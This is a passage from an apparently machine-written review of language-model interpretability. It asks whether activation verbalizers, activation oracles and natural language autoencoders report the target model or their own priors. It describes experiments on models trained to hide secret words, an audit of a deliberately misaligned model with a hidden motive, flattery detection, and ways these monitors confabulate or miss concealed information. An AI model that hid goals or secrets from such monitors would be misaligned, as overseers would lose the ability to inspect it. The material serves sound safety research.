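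Even so, this is the best evidence that people can learn a machine concept that has no human name. It's weaker evidence that they need a new word for it, since the grandmasters learned from examples alone. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the researchers call it "difficult to label these concepts without oversimplifying them", and then describe one as, roughly, maneuvers that span the whole board.

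The players also commented in ordinary chess language. One called a bishop move clever because it provoked a pawn advance that left a weakness. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles, for example by giving less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same program, found many strong correspondences between the program's representations and human concepts. AlphaZero may therefore use many of the same chess concepts as humans and differ mainly in which ones it applies in a given position.

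Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but they think it would be too clumsy to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses. That is a good reason to coin a word for a concept once somebody understands it, but it doesn't help an interpreter find the concept in the first place.

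### Restricting the vocabulary

The opposite proposal is to give interpreters fewer words. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free English labels with a small formal language modeled on the search patterns programmers use. A *symbol* matches an exact string. A *lexeme* matches any form of a word, so the lexeme "color" covers "colors" and "coloring". A *field* matches a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". An explainer can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict a pattern to a context, so that a color word counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". The label for a feature that activates on times of day followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

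These labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones when GPT-4o mini both wrote and scored them, and they were more consistent. When GPT-4o mini labeled the same GPT-2 features several times from different samples of text, it produced the identical label 33.6 percent of the time in the formal language, compared with 12.2 percent and 0 percent for two standard methods that use free-form English. The formal labels were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139.

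Some of the consistency is due to the format. If an explainer had only ten labels and picked at random, its labels would match 10 percent of the time. Counting identical strings also treats "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" as different labels, though a reader might not. A study with 24 AI experts is better evidence. They read a label and wrote phrases that should or shouldn't activate the feature, and on 9 of 12 features they did at least as well with the formal labels as with the English ones. One English label said that the phrase "expected to" often indicates anticipation, which led one participant to wrongly think the feature wouldn't activate when the phrase didn't indicate anticipation.

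The restriction also limits what a label can express. A semantic regex describes the text that activates a feature, so it cannot describe the feature's effects, such as making the model plan a rhyme. In an example from Boggust and colleagues, a feature is active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its label, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would also activate it. When a feature responds to many unrelated things, its label becomes an incoherent list.

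The language doesn't remove the explainer's concepts either. The word inside a field can be any English category, so an explainer that sees a theme of knowledge in French chat can write `[:field knowledge:]`. People designed the language by looking through thousands of features and adding a component whenever they recognized a recurring pattern, so a pattern that nobody recognized would not have led to a new component.

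### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of concepts radically different from our own. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973), he treats a conceptual scheme, the categories an observer uses to sort the world, as something that comes with a language. On his account, two schemes differ only if speakers can't translate one language into the other.

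If an alien language can't be translated at all, one possible reason to think its speakers still have a conceptual scheme is that the language organizes the world. But organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, and anyone who can tell which things an alien language arranges already shares some of its concepts. Another possible reason is that the alien scheme fits all possible experience. Davidson thinks this only means that the scheme is true. It would then be largely true but untranslatable, and he argues that we have no grasp of truth apart from translation. To say when "Schnee ist weiß" is true, an English speaker has to use an English sentence that translates it, as in "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white."

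Davidson was writing about speakers, so applying his argument to networks takes an extra step. It applies only weakly to AlphaZero, which produces no language. The evidence that AlphaZero has concepts is that it wins and that others can learn from its moves, and neither depends on translation. The argument applies more directly to language models, whose sentences people mostly understand. It challenges the idea that even apparently shared concepts differ between people and machines, because a researcher explaining how $\text{sentiment}_M$ differs from sentiment needs many other words that apply to the model in their usual sense. Davidson made a similar point about Kuhn, who described old scientific theories very well in modern language.

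Davidson accepts small failures of translation. He writes that "we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough", because everything around them still translates. But he denies that such failures reveal a different conceptual scheme rather than different beliefs. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, the friend probably uses the word "yawl" differently. Similarly, Gemma could be wrong about what "lack" means, but the word shortens its answers so reliably that it seems fairer to translate "lack", in this kind of prompt, as "brief".

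Defenders of this view can reply to Davidson that it requires only local failures of translation. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, points out that Kuhn limited the problem to small groups of terms that scientists define by means of each other, within a language that otherwise translates easily. Sankey also denies that understanding requires translation. Children learn their first language without translating it, and bilingual people can understand an expression that has no equivalent in their other language. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero in a similar way, by working through positions.

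So Davidson gives good reason to doubt that a language model's concepts are wholly alien, but his argument does little to show that any particular label is correct. A safety researcher could translate nearly everything a model represents and still lack a word for the state that matters most for safety.

### The nearest word

Sankey's example of a term that is hard to translate is "dephlogisticated air". Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston used the phrase for a gas in which things burned especially well. Modern chemistry has no equivalent term because it has no phlogiston, but the gas was sometimes oxygen. A reader could have used the phrase to predict quite well which jars would make a candle flare up without learning from it that the chemists lacked the right category.

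An interpreter that has to answer in fluent English is in the same position. In simplified form, an explainer picks the label that best fits the feature from the set $W$ of labels it is able to write:

$$\hat{w} = \underset{w \in W}{\arg\max}\; \text{fit}(w)$$

This always produces a label, even when every label in $W$ fits badly. A person who has no word for something can hesitate, point to examples or say "it's a bit like...". An explainer could do the same, but the usual pipeline requires one short phrase, and the nearest available word reads as smoothly as an accurate one.

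The score isn't a reliable sign that a word is missing. A low score can have other causes, and the score won't be low if the nearest existing word fits most of the feature's activity.

Scoring also discourages new words. If an explainer coined a term, a scorer that had never seen it couldn't use it to predict anything, so a familiar but slightly wrong word would score higher. Models can perform poorly even when a new word has a close synonym. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word of a sentence with a near-synonymous neologism nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

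NLAs have a version of the same problem. A description doesn't show what it leaves out of the activation, or whether English has words for it. The garbled text that some early verbalizers produced may have been only a private code, or some of it may have stood for distinctions that are awkward to express in English. The penalty for unreadable text discourages such text in either case.

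## Do descriptions report the target model or the interpreter?

An activation often doesn't fully determine how it should be described, but the interpreter writes a fluent description anyway. The views disagree about where the rest of the content comes from. When the interpreter and the target model differ, descriptions should follow the interpreter if labels carry the interpreter's concepts, and the target model if the categories are already in it.

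Usually nobody can tell whether a description reports the target model or the interpreter, because the two models have learned much the same things. Several groups have therefore made the models differ on purpose, or removed the activation to see what the interpreter can do without it.

### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of verbalizer on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. *Patchscopes*, which needs no training, inserts a single activation into a copy of the target model and has the copy complete a sentence about it. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about the activations of a whole text.

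The standard tests use simple facts. For example, the target model processes a text that names the United States, and the verbalizer has to produce the word "dollar" from the activations. Li and colleagues added a baseline that earlier work lacked, in which they gave the same model the text and the question but no activations.

On Llama, the trained verbalizer and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline scored 0.68, ahead of LIT at 0.61 and Patchscopes at 0.27. Patchscopes scored lowest on both models even though it got one attempt for every layer of the model and needed only one correct attempt.

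A verbalizer that recovers the words "United States" from the activations can therefore supply "dollar" from its own training. To check that the activations contain enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from them. Given the activations of every token, it reproduced the text almost word for word. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstructed text scored 0.82 on currencies, where LIT scored 0.79, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, where LIT scored 0.84. A good score on these tests is therefore no evidence that verbalizers do more than reconstruct the text and answer from their own knowledge, though the results don't prove that they work this way.

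### PersonaQA

For a harder test, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They trained target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but never gave the verbalizers any of this text. A verbalizer can then answer correctly only by reading the answer from the target model or by guessing.

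The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. LIT named the right country for 72 percent of people in the first version, 3 percent in the second and none in the third. The text-only baseline scored 36, 2 and 0 percent.

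The results from the shuffled version suggest that the verbalizer succeeded in the first version by relying on stereotypes rather than by reading the target model. In the shuffled version, the target model had learned that a person came from an unexpected country, but the verbalizer still gave the expected one. Li and colleagues confirmed this by grading the verbalizer's answers, which matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the attributes the target model had learned.

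The zeros are harder to interpret. The researchers confirmed that the target model had learned the made-up facts, but a fact can be stored in a model's weights without being present in a particular activation. They averaged their results over layers 1 to 15 of Llama's 32, and the model may retrieve some facts in later layers. Even a perfect verbalizer couldn't recover those facts from the earlier activations. This can explain missing answers, but not why the answers in the shuffled version leaned toward the stereotypes.

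They also ran the reverse test, training the verbalizer on the made-up facts but leaving the target model as an ordinary Llama. A faithful verbalizer should score about zero, since the target doesn't contain those facts. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute.

These numbers need a correction for guessing, because this version of the dataset had at most ten possible answers for each attribute. A verbalizer that had learned only the list of ten countries would be right about one time in ten, so 0.12 is close to chance. The 0.45 for food is hard to reach by guessing, unless a few foods were much more common than the others. A comparison with a related experiment avoids some of this difficulty. In that experiment, both the verbalizer and the target model had learned the made-up facts:

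| Attribute | LIT, target had learned the facts | LIT, target had not |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The verbalizer did no better when the target model had the information. Whether the scores come from memory or guessing, they depend very little on the target model. However, a simple classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the target's activations scored between 0.18 and 0.38, not much better than LIT, so the facts may have been barely readable from these activations by any method.

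The study is also limited to models with about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would be more faithful. The verbalizers it tested predate activation oracles and NLAs. Patchscopes also gave unstable results. Running the same tests in a different order raised its average on Llama from 0.38 to 0.49.

The results complicate the argument that a copy of the target model makes the best interpreter. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the standard facts. It scored 0.00 on currencies, though it got 85 percent of those right when it could read the text. Ministral evidently had the facts but lacked the skill of reading Llama's activations, and being a copy does seem to help with that skill. But a copy also gives the same answers as its target when it isn't reading anything, so its accuracy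 on facts they share reveals little about whether it is reading the target's activations.

### One text, several models

A verbalizer may guess from the text, so a good test should hold the text fixed and change the target model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. They trained three variants of each model, each to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They did not retrain the verbalizers on these variants.

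The researchers then gave the three variants of each model identical prompts that contained none of the secret words. Descriptions of these prompts named the variant's own word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions, and another variant's word at no more than 2.8 percent. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have produced the same descriptions for all three variants, and it couldn't have identified the variant from its own knowledge.

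This is the clearest evidence that a description can report the target model. It shows that the verbalizer can name one word already in its vocabulary when training has pushed that word into the activations. At three quarters or more of the positions, the description didn't name the word.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the same NLAs in a more direct way. They subtracted the original model's activation from the activation of its altered copy, for the same text $x$ and token position $p$:

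$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\,\theta_{ft}) - h_p(x;\,\theta_{orig})$$

Here $\theta_{orig}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{ft}$ for the weights after the extra training. Whatever the two models share cancels out, including most of what they represent about the text. The verbalizer's description of the remainder named the secret word for most of the altered models. The best positions were before the user's message, where the activations can't depend on what the user wrote.

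Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added and subtracted the activations for words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No text had produced the combined activation, but the NLA's descriptions named the expected word (here, "queen") 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. This shows that the verbalizer responds to what is in the activation and in what direction. It's weaker evidence that "queen" itself comes from the activation, because a verbalizer that detects "king" and "woman" could infer "queen" from its own knowledge. They acknowledge that their verbalizers might make inferences that go beyond the activation.

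### Oracles that stop reporting a word

A verbalizer that was never trained on an altered model can sometimes read that model's secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that a verbalizer trained on the altered model did worse.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". The cooperative copies gave hints, while stricter ones refused to discuss the secret. The researchers then trained activation oracles, the verbalizers that answer questions about activations. All the oracles got the same kind of training questions, but the base oracle learned from the original Qwen's activations, and each of the others learned from the activations of a copy with a secret.

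The effect was clearest for cooperative copies whose only extra training was the word game. The base oracle gave the exact hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles that had learned from a copy with a different secret and 35 percent for those that had learned from a copy with the same secret. Counting near misses, such as a close associate of the word, raised the figures to 99, 86 and 51 percent. With the strict copies, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

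The drop from 94 to 71 percent suggests that training on an altered model does some general damage, while the further drop to 35 percent is specific to one word. Bersia and Gaintseva checked this with a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability but still found "moon", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse.

The likely explanation is that a concept present in every training example is useless for answering the training questions. Suppose that a copy's activation on a text $x$ is roughly

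$$h(x) = u(x) + c$$

where $u(x)$ depends on the text and $c$ is a trace of "leaf" that appears everywhere. The right answer $y$ to a training question depends on the text. Because $c$ never changes, it has no mutual information with the answer:

$$I(c;\,y) = 0$$

An oracle loses nothing by ignoring $c$, but if it responds to $c$ by writing "leaf", it will almost always be wrong, since few of the questions are about leaves. Training should therefore teach it to discount the trace. The base oracle never had $c$ in its training data, so it reports "leaf" as it would for any text about leaves.

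Bersia and Gaintseva don't test this explanation directly, but their other results fit it. The oracle hadn't lost the information, since a simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations at layer 33 far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. The problem was in turning that information into an answer. Removing the oracle's special training from only layers 18 to 23 made the hidden word much more likely to appear. Removing it from earlier layers didn't help and sometimes made things worse.

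Here the oracle leaves out something that the target model clearly represents and that has an ordinary name, whereas the verbalizer in PersonaQA wrote things the target had never learned. Both failures depend on the interpreter's training, but the omission is harder for a reader to notice, because an answer that doesn't mention leaves looks like an answer about a model that has nothing to do with leaves.

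The experiment used one base model and five words, so it can't show how often this happens. The reasoning could extend to NLAs, though, because a description doesn't have to include the part of an activation that never changes. The reconstructor can supply that part through the learned offset it adds to every output. However, in Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model, an NLA did mention the model's hidden motive, generally more often as training went on. That motive may have been more active on some texts than on others, in which case mentioning it would have helped the reconstruction.

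### False details in NLA descriptions

NLAs leave things out, and they also make things up, which researchers call confabulation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA for a small Qwen model correctly described the text as revealing someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell".

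Every name is wrong, though the kind of information is right and all three surnames contain "ell", as Grizzell does. The activation seems to have encoded that a real name was coming, and perhaps part of its spelling, and the verbalizer filled in the rest with plausible-sounding names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and compare them with the original text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description cited a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

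The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. In practice, the researchers read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to recurring details.

Bayes' rule gives one way to understand the pattern. If $d$ is a possible description and $h$ the activation, a verbalizer that weighed its evidence well would follow

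$$P(d \mid h) \;\propto\; P(h \mid d)\,P(d)$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the description fits the activation, and the second measures how likely the interpreter would be to write it regardless of the activation. If an activation clearly indicates Korean history but hardly distinguishes one chronicle from another, the description's theme will come from the activation and the choice of chronicle from the interpreter's expectations. The stereotyped answers in PersonaQA also fit this account. Nobody has shown that verbalizers combine these factors as the rule requires, and the oracles that suppressed "leaf" clearly don't.

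People may do something similar. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* in which psychologists asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs afterward. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. A later study suggested that people combine internal evidence with outside cues, and that misleading cues affect them more when the internal evidence is weak. The psychologists could identify the false explanations only because they had recorded the original choices. NLA researchers can check explanations against the original text, but they have no such record of what the model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore say that their error rates apply only to claims about the text.

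The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though the reward should favor true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. An invented Korean chronicle, for example, still moves the reconstruction toward Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore treats whether a claim affects the reconstruction and whether it is true as separate questions.

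Lek and colleagues report a less favorable trend. When they repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs released by Anthropic and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites another team's finding that nearly every NLA description contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

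The flat rate and the rising one may both be right, because the two groups used different target models and different AI judges. Lek and colleagues' judge also had only the source text, so it could count a correct claim about what the target model predicted would come next as unsupported. Their percentages may therefore overstate how much of the NLAs' output is made up, though this can't explain the Kristopher Ellis case.

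The same descriptions were still useful. Given only a description from one of the four released NLAs, an AI judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. A description can evidently carry a lot of information about the target model even when its sentences are mostly unsupported. Longer training may not improve this balance between information and unsupported claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which tests whether NLAs can reveal things like silent fabrication, found that every test score rose early in training but that some could fall with extended training.

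### Confidence and better oracles

An interpreter that mixes reading with guessing would be less of a problem if it marked its guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether activation oracles can do this, using twenty secret words and four oracles for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles received only activations, so an oracle that didn't read them could be right at most one time in twenty.

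The researchers asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings didn't help identify which answers were correct. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

Asking the same question twenty times and measuring how often the answers agreed was a much better guide to correctness than the oracle's stated confidence. In one pair of examples, its stated confidence was 100 percent for both a correct and an incorrect answer, but 75 percent of repeated samples agreed on the correct answer and 10 percent on the incorrect one. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had higher agreement 72 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the oracle.

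The best method, giving the oracle the twenty candidate words and comparing the probability it assigned to each, raised accuracy from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. They were words like "secret" and "password", often taken from the question. On those same samples, comparing the candidates identified the right word a third to a half of the time. So oracles extract more information about the target model than their free-text answers show, and part of what they write instead comes from the questioner's wording.

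However, an oracle that has to choose from a list of twenty words will choose one of them even if the target model is hiding a word that isn't on the list, and an auditor who can write the list has already supplied the categories.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a related problem in oracles they had trained. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented the claim that users had chosen the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. They find such inventions harder to interpret than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a story around the question.

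In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how the oracles are trained. They suspected that the usual question-and-answer data rewarded guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from several layers at once and trained it on text that the target model itself had written.

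On their collection of tests, where zero is chance, the full recipe raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, while the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The new questions initially increased hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. With the later changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Supplying activations from more token positions also reduced hallucinations, as one would expect if the oracle relies on its prior assumptions when it has little evidence.

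Some of the oracles' apparent failures came from a bias toward one answer. Earlier work had found that oracles were no better than chance at detecting when a model was flattering a user. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test of flattery detection, an oracle's answers were right half the time, but the relative probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No" ranked a flattering example above an honest one 83 percent of the time.

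They also recommend repeated sampling. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases had such an answer.

Agreement across repeated samples shows what an interpreter reliably produces, which isn't always what it has read from the target model. Agreement helps identify secret words because wrong answers tend to be scattered or generic. But a stereotype would presumably recur in every sample, so repeated sampling might have made Li and colleagues' verbalizer look more trustworthy where it was wrong.

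One of Bauer and colleagues' tests addresses this better. It gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in texts that began differently, and checks whether the answer changes. Their new oracles did considerably better on it than earlier ones. They also mention an early attempt to train a model on the text alone. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of that result to present it as strong evidence.

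### An experiment that would separate the two

Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the target model and the interpreter give different answers. If the interpreter changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. This is a good design, but their experiments and the secret-word studies all concern facts or single words, whereas the dispute about imported categories concerns where one category stops and another begins.

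A version for categories could use an invented word. Researchers would train one copy of a model to call anything triangular a "dax", and another to call anything red a "dax". Both copies would call a red triangle a "dax", but only the first would call a blue triangle one. The researchers would use each copy as a target model and also make an interpreter from each, giving four pairings. Each interpreter would then describe both target models' activations on texts about red squares.

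Let $q(T, I)$ be the share of descriptions that call the red square a dax, where $T$ is the rule that the target model learned and $I$ is the interpreter's rule. Two differences matter:

$$E_{target} = q(\text{red}, I) - q(\text{triangle}, I)$$

$$E_{interpreter} = q(T, \text{red}) - q(T, \text{triangle})$$

If descriptions report the target model, the first number should be close to 1 and the second close to 0. If they reflect the interpreter's category, the reverse should hold. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues changed the target model and kept the interpreter the same, while Li and colleagues taught an interpreter new facts and kept its target the same. An experiment that varied both, in every combination, would show how much each contributes to the same description.

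The earlier results suggest several precautions. Before attributing an error to the interpreter, the researchers should confirm that a simple classifier can read the target's verdict from the activations, which was in doubt in the PersonaQA experiments. The interpreter's training texts should include both daxes and things that aren't daxes, or it may learn to ignore the concept. The interpreter should also be able to answer that it can't tell, so that the researchers don't count a guess as a report.

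A realist could object that dax is an artificial category and that models trained on ordinary text will seldom disagree so sharply. This is a fair point about how often interpreters import categories, since the experiment would only show what an interpreter does when such a disagreement exists.

Adding an interpreter that has never learned the word "dax" would also test the view that machine concepts need new words. If the target uses the triangle rule, a good interpreter might describe a blue triangle as belonging to some group of three-sided things. A worse one would write "geometry", and a scorer that had seen only texts about triangles would probably rate that description highly.

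## Can a second model catch a wrong category?

A scorer can expose a bad label only if the test includes texts where the label is wrong. Suppose a feature is active on passages about legal deadlines, such as the last day to file an appeal, and an explainer labels it "legal text". The label is too broad because the feature is inactive on wills, contracts and court opinions that mention no deadline.

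The scorer reads 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random passages, 2 of which are legal texts without deadlines. It applies the label perfectly, so it answers yes to the 100 activating passages and to the 2 legal ones. It gets 198 of 200 right, so the label scores 99 percent. If the researchers replace the random passages with 100 legal passages that mention no deadlines, the scorer answers yes to everything, and the label scores 50 percent, the same as the label "text" would.

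If $q$ is the share of comparison passages that fit the label without activating the feature, a label that fits all the activating passages gets

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

Only $q$ changed between the two tests. The scorer had no bias toward the explainer's concepts, and a lawyer reading the same passages would have given the same answers.

Random comparisons lower the scores of labels that are too narrow much more than those of labels that are too broad. If the explainer had written "tax deadlines", and only 30 of the 100 activating passages were about tax, the scorer would have missed the other 70 and the label would have scored about 65 percent. An explainer that tends to choose broad themes therefore has an advantage in the usual test, which may explain why "knowledge and understanding" scored 0.89 on French chat.

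Choosing harder comparisons takes some luck or insight, because anyone who thinks to collect legal passages without deadlines has nearly found the right label already. A model can instead write new texts from the label, as some of the agents and input tests described earlier do. This test and the comparisons make up for each other's weaknesses. Most passages written to fit "legal text" would mention no deadline, so the feature would be inactive on them and the label would fail. But a label that is too narrow, such as "tax deadlines", would pass, because every passage written to fit it would activate the feature.

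The SAE itself can also supply hard comparisons. In a case study by Kim and colleagues, whose DECODE system helps people check labels, an expert compared two similar features of Gemma 2 9B. One was active on words like "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The first seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state". A label such as "words starting with 'sta'" could pass a test on random text, but texts that activate the neighboring feature would reveal the exception.

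### What moves a score

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such choices matter by scoring SAE features from two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the pipeline at a time. The study used four collections of text, five random samples of activating texts, two explainers, several wordings of each label and three SAE designs.

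They also used four scores: simulation, detection, *fuzzing* and *purity*. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with some words marked and judges whether they are the words the label describes. Purity measures whether the feature is most active on the texts that fit the label. The table shows the percentage of the variation in each score that comes from each of the five sources.

| Model and score | Corpus | Sample | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
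|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Corpus and sample together accounted for more than half the variation in every row except fuzzing on Apertus. In that row, the wording of the label was the largest source, even though the paraphrases were meant to keep its meaning. The design of the SAE accounted for little of the variation, although these scores are often used to compare SAE designs. The percentages are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of choices.

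Some of the effect of the corpus may be real, since a feature for legal deadlines should behave differently on computer code than on news. But the researchers found the same instability between two collections of general web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one collection overlapped with the ten best on the other less than expected by chance.

The sample's effect on the simulation score is harder to defend. For one Pythia feature, five samples led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The difference must therefore have come mostly from the texts used for scoring. The detection score for the same feature was 0.65 every time.

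Detection is steadier, but the test can be too small to show that a label is too broad. The test used ten highly active texts and ten random texts on which the feature was inactive. If 2 percent of such random texts are legal passages without deadlines, the chance that a set of ten contains none is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82 percent, and the label "legal text" would then get a perfect score.

The result for explainers bears most directly on whether labels carry the interpreter's concepts. The researchers compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini, using the intraclass correlation (ICC):

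$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score when the explainer changes. An ICC near 1 means that a feature keeps roughly the same score whichever model labels it. For detection, the ICC was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus, which the researchers consider good.

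By this measure, the explainers' labels largely succeeded and failed on the same features. This is evidence against a simple version of the import view, because if each explainer imposed its own categories regardless of the feature, their labels should succeed on different features. The other scores were less stable, with ICCs of 0.57 and 0.44 for simulation, 0.48 and 0.29 for purity, and 0.30 and 0.13 for fuzzing.

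Even the detection result is compatible with a subtler version of the view. The study compared only two explainers, which were probably trained on much of the same text and may share many concepts. Gemini Flash also scored all the labels, including its own. Two labels can also get nearly the same score while naming different categories. In the invented example, "legal text" would score 99 percent against random passages and "legal deadlines" 100 percent. On Pythia, both explainers' labels averaged about 0.64 on detection, where guessing gets 0.5, so their similarity partly reflects that neither set was very good.

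### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score at least shows that the target model has learned something for the label to describe. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. They removed what Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

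In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as the labels for trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The pipeline could still give low scores. Fuzzing scores fell close to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word never had the same input twice.

The labels for the random networks can be correct. A network with random weights still responds to the same word in similar ways, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one word, and an explainer can name that word. But the category comes from the text that passed through the network, not from anything the network learned. If a high score were a sign that a target model had learned its own categories, it would also be a sign that these random networks had learned theirs.

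Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it tended to stay low. Entropy was also high when the input was noise, so it doesn't measure abstraction by itself. High entropy together with a good label score is more informative. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same pipeline on a random network for comparison.

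Measures of the SAE itself don't show whether it has found the true features. According to van der Ben and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can reconstruct activations well with few active features while detecting only a small subset of the true features.

### When several models agree

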